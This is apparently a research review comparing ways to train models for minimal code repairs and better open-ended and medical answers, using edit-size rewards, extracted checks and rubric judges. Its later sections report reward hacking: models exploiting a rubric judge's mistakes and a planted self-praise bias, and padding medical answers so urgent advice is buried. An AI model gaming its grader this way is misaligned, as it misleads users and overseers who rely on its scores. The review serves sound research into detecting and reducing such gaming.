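Large repairs can waste a reviewer's time, and they can also change what the code does. Among 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task again in a different way. About 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. In one case, GPT-5.5's repair wrote a single list to a file where the original code wrote one record per line, which could break any program that reads the file.

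### Better-worded requests

Zhu and colleagues cut the average excess by a third by adding only "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the prompt. This request lowered the excess in all 50 model settings and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. The excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, but only from 0.070 to 0.056 for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

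More specific requests worked even better on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Request | Passed | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a three-line limit | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line limit removed 80% of the excess. It suits this test because every known fix changes only one or two lines, but it would have ruled out the better nushell patch, which changed seven files.

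Asking for the missing quality is less reliable with some weaker models. In *PAFT*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to fix real Java bugs "with the minimal change". Its pass rate rose from 5.8% to 8.3%, but its passing patches changed 149 characters on average, up from 143 without the request.

### Training a model to make small edits

Zhu and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,141 broken programs. For SFT, they used the known fixes. They also tried SFT on the model's own smallest passing repairs, and DPO with its smallest passing repair preferred to its largest. For reinforcement learning, a failed repair earned −0.2 and a passing one earned 0.1 − E. They tested the models on the 14 kinds of damage used in training and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` and `max`:

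| Training | Passed, familiar damage | Passed, new damage | Excess, new damage | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| SFT on the model's own small repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with an edit-size term | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model trained with SFT on the known fixes undid familiar damage almost perfectly, but it failed more than half the time on new damage and lost nearly half of its general coding score. The model trained with reinforcement learning did about equally well on both kinds of damage and kept its general coding ability. When the reward covered correctness alone, the model passed 73.5% of the new cases with an excess of 0.189, so the edit-size term made a large difference. The preference for small edits also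 carried over to real Java bugs, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the pass rate hardly changed.

This is strong evidence for scoring a quality directly, but weaker evidence against human demonstrations, because the SFT examples came from a program that damaged code and then undid the damage. The model could do well in training by learning to reverse 14 kinds of damage, whereas people's bugs and fixes vary much more. In the *PAFT* study, ordinary SFT on 1,535 pairs of buggy and fixed programs, from beginners' exercises to contest problems, did generalize to real Java bugs. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's average edit fell from 191 characters to 102, and its pass rate rose slightly, from 9.7% to 10.2%. A modified version of SFT, which gave double weight to code that the buggy and fixed programs shared, cut the average edit to 69 characters and raised the pass rate to 13.0%.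 But ordinary SFT lowered the pass rate of one of the other two models.

The edit-size reward also depends on a kind of demonstration, the known fix, but it uses only the fix's size. That size is the same for every attempt at a given bug, so it doesn't affect how two passing patches compare. It does affect how a passing patch compares with a failed one. The shop rewrite would earn 0.1 − 0.77 = −0.67, much less than the −0.2 for a patch that doesn't work. If the known fix were itself a large rewrite, the same patch could earn a positive reward. The known fix therefore adjusts the reward to the amount of change each bug requires, which a fixed limit on patch size can't do.

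Scoring a quality directly doesn't guarantee that it will improve. When Zhu and colleagues added their measure of branches and nesting to the reward, repairs added more complexity than when they rewarded correctness alone (0.769 compared with 0.677). Rewarding correctness and small edits, without scoring complexity, reduced the added complexity to 0.185. They suspect their complexity measure is too coarse for such small bugs.

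### An edit penalty without a known fix

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, designed a reward that needs only the buggy program, its tests and the model's attempts. D is the number of changed lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. A failed attempt earns 0, and a passing one earns

r = 1 − β · S((D − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation of D are calculated over the passing attempts in the same group. The function S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only when enough attempts in the group pass, so that the model learns to fix the bug before it learns to fix it neatly.

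The shop function has six lines, so D is 1/6 for the one-line patch and 1 for the rewrite. If four one-line patches and one rewrite pass, and β is 0.5, each patch gets a reward of 0.81 and the rewrite gets 0.56. The rewrite still scores higher than a failed patch, which it does not under Zhu and colleagues' reward.

Ke and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python and on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They counted how often it passed the tests, and how often it did so with no more line edits than the known fix:

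| Method | Python: passed | Python: passed with a minimal edit | Verilog: passed | Verilog: passed with a minimal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Request for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Reward for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Reward with edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

These results compare a model before and after training on correctness, which the earlier studies of maintainers and merged code didn't do. Correctness training raised the pass rate in both languages but made minimal fixes rarer, so the second premise holds for patch size here. Adding the edit penalty then made minimal fixes more common than they were before correctness training, without lowering the pass rate. VARL also produced human-sized edits without anyone specifying size, but it needed thousands of human fixes. A developer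 who already knows that patch size matters can use the edit penalty instead, which takes far fewer resources.

### Turning a reference answer into checks

Most qualities are harder to count than changed lines. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts checks from reference answers. A language model picks out the key points of each answer and the keywords for each point. It also writes short Python functions that check features such as length and formatting. The reward is the average of a content score and a style score.

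For each key point, the content score finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose the reference is the letter that says "We charged you twice on Monday and have refunded the second payment", with the keywords "charged", "twice", "Monday" and "refunded" for a single key point. The version that begins "On Monday we charged you twice" contains all four, but only three are in the same relative order, so it scores 0.75 even though the editor in the earlier example preferred it. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references per question and taking the best match.

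A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method averaged 31.1 on five benchmarks of open-ended requests, compared with 26.7 after SFT on the same number of examples and 30.5 after SFT on ten times as many. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 with the method, compared with 36.3 and 38.5 after the same two amounts of SFT. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the references and the checks, so these results don't show how well the method would preserve the qualities of human writing. The style checks cover only measurable features, and Jiang and colleagues rely on the keywords to capture tone indirectly.

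### Rubrics for medical answers

Rubrics can cover qualities that are harder to measure, because a language model judges whether an answer meets each written criterion. Gunjal and colleagues had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

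| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Here, every set of rubrics did much better than copying experts' answers. Reference answers still helped the model write better rubrics, so an example can be more useful as a source of criteria than as text to copy. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

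However, the test favours rubric training because HealthBench is also graded by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing. The trained models' scores would also have risen if they had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

### How models game rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked for such mistakes with a panel of three stronger models. They trained a Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had the panel review criteria that the judge had newly begun to count as met. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit for half of a two-part criterion, or for something the answer only implied. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

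The other problem was what the rubrics left out, and a better judge didn't solve it. When the panel of three models could see the rubric, it chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubric, it chose the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

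*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets an answer make up for missing the most important decision by mentioning several minor things. Before any training, naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward for a medical answer by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Training on this reward raised a 4-billion-parameter model's coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long answer.

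Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit only if it met every criterion in a group, raised the second score to 34.9. Rewriting each group and adding a condition that would void its credit raised the score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect.

In the same study, SFT on example answers released with the rubrics raised the score from 54.1 to 66.3. So the examples, whoever wrote them, conveyed qualities that the rubric reward had damaged. But SFT also lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on difficult science questions by 12 points, while rubric training raised it by 6.9. SFT's poor result in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment therefore doesn't settle which method is better for medical answers.

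Other experiments found similar gaming:

- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, scored models during training with both the training judge and a stronger one. In medicine, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then declined. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall to about 16 points.
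- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave judges a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. It did so sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

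### Finding out what the list left out

A defender of direct scoring can reply that developers should keep improving the list of criteria. If answers become too long, they can add a criterion for length and train again. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics before training starts. Improving the criteria is reasonable when the fault is easy to see, as it was when DeepSeek's model mixed languages.

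But somebody has to notice each fault first, and the usual score may not reveal it. The medical model's coverage rose while its answers got worse. Physicians had already written down that urgent advice shouldn't be buried, but this wasn't in the rubrics used for training. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria for likely mistakes, but removing those criteria made no difference to the overall score. They suggest that predicting how another model will go wrong is hard for a model writing rubrics and often takes human expertise.

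Models can help find faults. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draw up five categories of unnecessary edits. Five models labelled 500 repairs, and their labels agreed well on four of the categories. They agreed less on the fifth, whether a repair had changed the function's outputs or side effects, which may be the most serious fault for a user.

A quality left off the list doesn't always get worse. Rewarding small edits also made Zhu and colleagues' repairs less complex, since a patch of a few tokens has little room for new branches. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training improved writing by 16 points on separate criteria, even though it did so much harm in medicine. The effect depends on whether the easiest way to earn the listed points also improves the unlisted qualities. A developer can test this by keeping some criteria out of training, but only for qualities that someone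 has thought to write down. Human examples can also constrain qualities nobody wrote down, if the people who produced the examples had those qualities and the model learns them.
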